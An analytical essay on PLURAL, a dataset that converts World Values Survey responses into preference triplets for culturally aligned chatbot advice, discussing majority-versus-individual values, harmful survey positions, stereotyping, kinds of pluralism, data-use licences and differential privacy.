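One could also argue that the user probably shares the majority's values. The aim is then to serve the user, and the majority's view is only evidence of what the user thinks. It is weak evidence here, since advice based on it would go against the views of 40% of users. A single remark can outweigh it. If the user mentions having always put work first, and people in the minority are four times as likely to say this, the odds that the user agrees with the majority fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and the probability from 60% to 27%. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and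 What Signals?* similarly argues that information about a community can be a starting point when a chatbot knows little about someone, but should not override the values that person expresses.

Even a person's own general values predict their judgments poorly. The same researchers compared participants' answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values with the values they ranked highest in concrete situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a participant would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but much less in questions about their own life choices. A language model translated the situational rankings into Schwartz's terms, which adds noise. WVS items may predict better because they are more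 specific than Schwartz's values. Still, a country's average answer is a weak basis for advising one person on whether to emigrate.

A third argument is that somebody has to choose a model's values, and a population has a better democratic claim to do so than a company's staff. This is a good reason to give people a say, but survey respondents were not voting on what a chatbot should tell their neighbours. A survey average also lacks the rights that democracies use to protect individuals from majorities.

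A chatbot can avoid much of the problem by saying whose view it is reporting. "Many people here would expect you to stay" may be true and useful, and it leaves the decision to the user. PLURAL's triplets omit that attribution. The response to the Brazilian factory worker presents "do not join the unofficial strike" as the chatbot's own advice, although the position came from one woman's questionnaire.

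### Bribery and men's right to jobs

If a respondent strongly indicated that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to jobs than women, PLURAL's pipeline generates an argument for that position. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they do not impose their own values on the dataset.

There is a case for giving the answers the survey reports. If researchers removed every view they found objectionable, the data would make countries look more liberal than they are, and a few academics at an American university would have decided which opinions count. People with traditional views would keep getting advice based on premises they reject.

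One argument against giving the survey's answers is that they can harm people outside the conversation. Suppose a manager asks which of two equally qualified applicants to hire, and the chatbot recommends the man because jobs are scarce. The woman loses the job, though she may never have accepted the majority's view that men should come first. A clerk who takes money to speed up a permit likewise harms the applicants who can't pay. A chatbot could also give the same advice to thousands of managers and clerks.

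Agarwal and colleagues' claim to preserve values "exactly as they appear" in the survey is too strong, because the respondent gave only a rating and the generator wrote the argument for it. Someone who thinks bribery is occasionally justifiable might be thinking of a father who pays to have his sick child seen by a doctor, but the generator could defend an official who takes bribes for a second income.

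Representation seems to matter more when the advice concerns the user's own life, and bias seems to matter more when it concerns how to treat other people. A woman who wants to leave her job to raise children can reasonably expect a chatbot to take that wish seriously, and her decision doesn't deny anyone else a job. The distinction is less clear for questions about raising children, because parents are deciding for someone else. But it would at least help developers choose which question groups to train on, and the data can include views that not every model has to argue for.

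Training barely changed the adapters' scores on gender egalitarianism, possibly because of the base model's safety training. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether a larger change would be "faithful cultural representation, or the reproduction of harmful bias". They leave the question open, but their error measure, MAE, treats matching the survey as correct. A model that is more egalitarian than a country's managers want their society to be gets a higher MAE, so less egalitarian advice counts as an improvement. Reporting this dimension separately would avoid building an answer to the question into the average.

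### Stereotypes and dissenters

According to Agarwal and colleagues, a model risks stereotyping users if it defaults to the average view in their country, but risks erasing real cultural differences if it ignores national tendencies. The risk of stereotyping depends on how much people within a country differ.

People in the same country differ a lot in their values, judging by the Re3Culture data from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* reports an average difference in Schwartz scores of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Chance inflates the within-culture figure more, because the groups are smaller than the national samples. Even so, knowing only a user's country leaves out much of what distinguishes one person from another.

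A wrong guess does more harm if the user can't see that the chatbot has made one. In one prompting baseline, Agarwal and colleagues told the model the user's country and instructed it not to mention the country. That is harmless in an experiment, but in a product it would prevent users from finding out that their nationality had affected the advice. A country adapter could have the same effect without any instruction.

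Such a system would serve users like the Japanese evaluator who cared more about individual expression than harmony badly. This person could recognise a response as typical of Japan and still not want it. Agarwal and colleagues asked about typicality because they were testing for national tendencies, and individuals deviate from those. A high typicality score therefore doesn't show that the system would give people good advice. People who disagree with their family and neighbours may also have the most reason to ask a chatbot, since they have fewer people to turn to.

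Re3Culture suggests that people's perceptions of their community can also lag behind its members' priorities and repeat stereotypes. Participants' own values were similar, but not identical, to those they attributed to their community. When language models simulated members of a culture, their answers were closer to the perceived community values than to participants' personal values in nearly every culture tested. PLURAL has an advantage here because most survey items ask respondents for their own opinion.

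### What do users want?

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* also reports a questionnaire about when people want cultural alignment. Over 80% of respondents in the four countries considered it at least "somewhat necessary". They saw the greatest need for it in problem-solving, values and ethics, recommendations and planning, and advice on personal matters and relationships. They also expected to use chatbots more for value-laden purposes in future, often by about 30% or more, and most said better alignment would make them more willing to do so.

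"Somewhat necessary" is a low threshold. The researchers also seem to have asked these questions on the recruitment form for a paid study of cultural values, so applicants had some reason to say that culture matters. The researchers admitted only people with at least some familiarity with language models.

People who want a culturally aligned chatbot may not want to hear the majority's opinion. Someone in Seoul who asks for relationship advice may want a chatbot that understands what parents there expect at a wedding, and may then want help refusing it. The reasons people gave for avoiding chatbots included cultural mismatch, but also unreliability and a lack of personal context, and a national average can't supply that context.

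### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues (2024) separate these aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, a pluralistic system can show a range of values, let people steer it towards particular values, or reflect how values are distributed in a population.

A model that shows a range of views would answer a question about divorce by setting out several reasonable positions. Each triplet already has two well-argued responses to the same dilemma, so a developer could merge them into one answer and train a model to imitate it. DPO would be the wrong method, because it makes one of the two responses less likely. The developer should also check the survey to see whether people hold both positions, since the generator chose how to argue the opposing one. Someone would still have to decide which positions are reasonable, because the share of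 people who accept bribery, for example, doesn't show whether a defence of it belongs in the answer.

A steerable model adapts to the values someone specifies. PLURAL suits this aim best, because a developer can put a respondent's own answers in the prompt during training. Users could then say that their religion matters more to them than their career, and the model wouldn't have to infer this from their nationality. Country adapters are a cruder version that steers the model by nationality. Steering also needs limits, since a user can state values that would justify cheating someone else.

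Matching a distribution means giving each view as often as people hold it. If 60% of a country accepts divorce, the model would support it in six conversations out of ten. That is useful for simulating public opinion, such as when testing a questionnaire, but it is a strange way to advise people, because two users with the same problem could get opposite answers by chance. Triplets are also a poor source for the distribution, because a hundred respondents give only a rough estimate of each percentage and DPO can exaggerate majorities. The full survey already contains the percentages.

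### May researchers publish the triplets?

Survey respondents also have an interest in how their answers are used. The Brazilians answered in 2018 and the Americans in 2017, years before ChatGPT, so they could hardly have expected a language model to write arguments on their behalf. General consent to research might cover an academic dataset, but it less plausibly covers a commercial chatbot. Both survey programmes promise anonymity, and IHSN notes that each national team checked its data for confidentiality for an earlier joint file. Anonymity keeps respondents from being identified, but it gives them no say in what others use their answers to defend.

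The rules for users depend partly on where they obtained the data. The World Values Survey and GESIS offer identical copies of the joint file, and PLURAL's reference list cites the World Values Survey's copy. The World Values Survey allows non-profit use and forbids redistribution of the data files, but its conditions do not mention text derived from the data. A triplet is not a data file, but the conversion is meant to keep the respondent's answers recoverable, so the better it works, the closer publishing PLURAL comes to publishing the answers. Agarwal and colleagues also describe the dataset as providing "participant-level value and demographic profiles".

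GESIS's *Usage regulations* (2023) are stricter. They forbid users from sharing data with third parties without permission and from publishing individual cases, even those with no direct personal reference. Anyone who built triplets from the GESIS copy would probably need written permission, which the regulations allow GESIS to grant.

Generating the triplets raises a separate data-sharing problem, because GPT-5 Mini is available only as an online service and every Stage 1 call includes a respondent's profile and answers. In a more recent notice, GESIS announced new terms that prohibit the use of its data with online generative AI and treat uploads to services like ChatGPT as transfers to third parties. It plans to finish introducing them by the end of 2026. ICPSR, an American data archive, distinguishes between language models partly by whether they retain what users provide. A team rebuilding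 the pipeline could reduce the risk by running open models on its own computers, although GESIS also restricts other uses of AI.

### What differential privacy offers and costs

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person's answer from a trained model. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, apply it to WVS answers. They consider two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single label, and require of the training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ that for every set of possible models $\mathcal{O}$

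$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in \mathcal{O}] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in \mathcal{O}]$$

A small $\epsilon$ means training would probably have produced much the same model if one label had been different. At $\epsilon = 1$, one label can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. At $\epsilon = 10$, the limit is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

The method that worked best was randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for survey questions that people tend to evade. It keeps a label with $K$ possible values with probability

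$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon}+K-1}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. Qi and colleagues tested it on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with each country's answers. A similarity of 1 would mean that the model's answers were distributed exactly like people's.

| Training | Chance that a four-option label stays the same | Similarity to people's answers |
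|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.686 |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 48% | 0.748 |
| $\epsilon = 5$ | 98% | 0.836 |
| $\epsilon = 10$ | 99.99% | 0.846 |
| No privacy protection | 100% | 0.843 |

Privacy protection does not appear to reduce the improvement from training at $\epsilon = 10$, but only because the method changes almost no labels. At $\epsilon = 1$, where the protection is meaningful, the model keeps about two-fifths of that improvement. The usual alternative, which adds noise during training, does worse. On WVS questions, its average error is 0.145 even with $\epsilon$ above 500, compared with 0.092 without protection.

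In the WVS tests, each label was a median of many people's answers, whereas PLURAL uses individual answers. Protecting only the trained model would also leave PLURAL's respondents exposed, because the triplets are public. The noise would have to go into the survey answers before they reach the generator. Respondents would then be protected because readers could never be sure that a triplet reflected its respondent's real view, but many triplets would support a view the respondent doesn't hold. On a four-step agreement scale at $\epsilon = 1$, a 60–40 split would shrink to about 53–47.

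A person's total $\epsilon$ rises with the number of answers, so 41 answers with $\epsilon = 1$ each add up to 41. Keeping the total at 1 would leave about 0.024 for each answer, and a four-option answer would then stay the same 25.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Differential privacy therefore suits national averages much better than triplets about individuals. Even with averages, it would not hide what a model has learned about Zimbabweans or Brazilians as a group, and it does not replace their consent.
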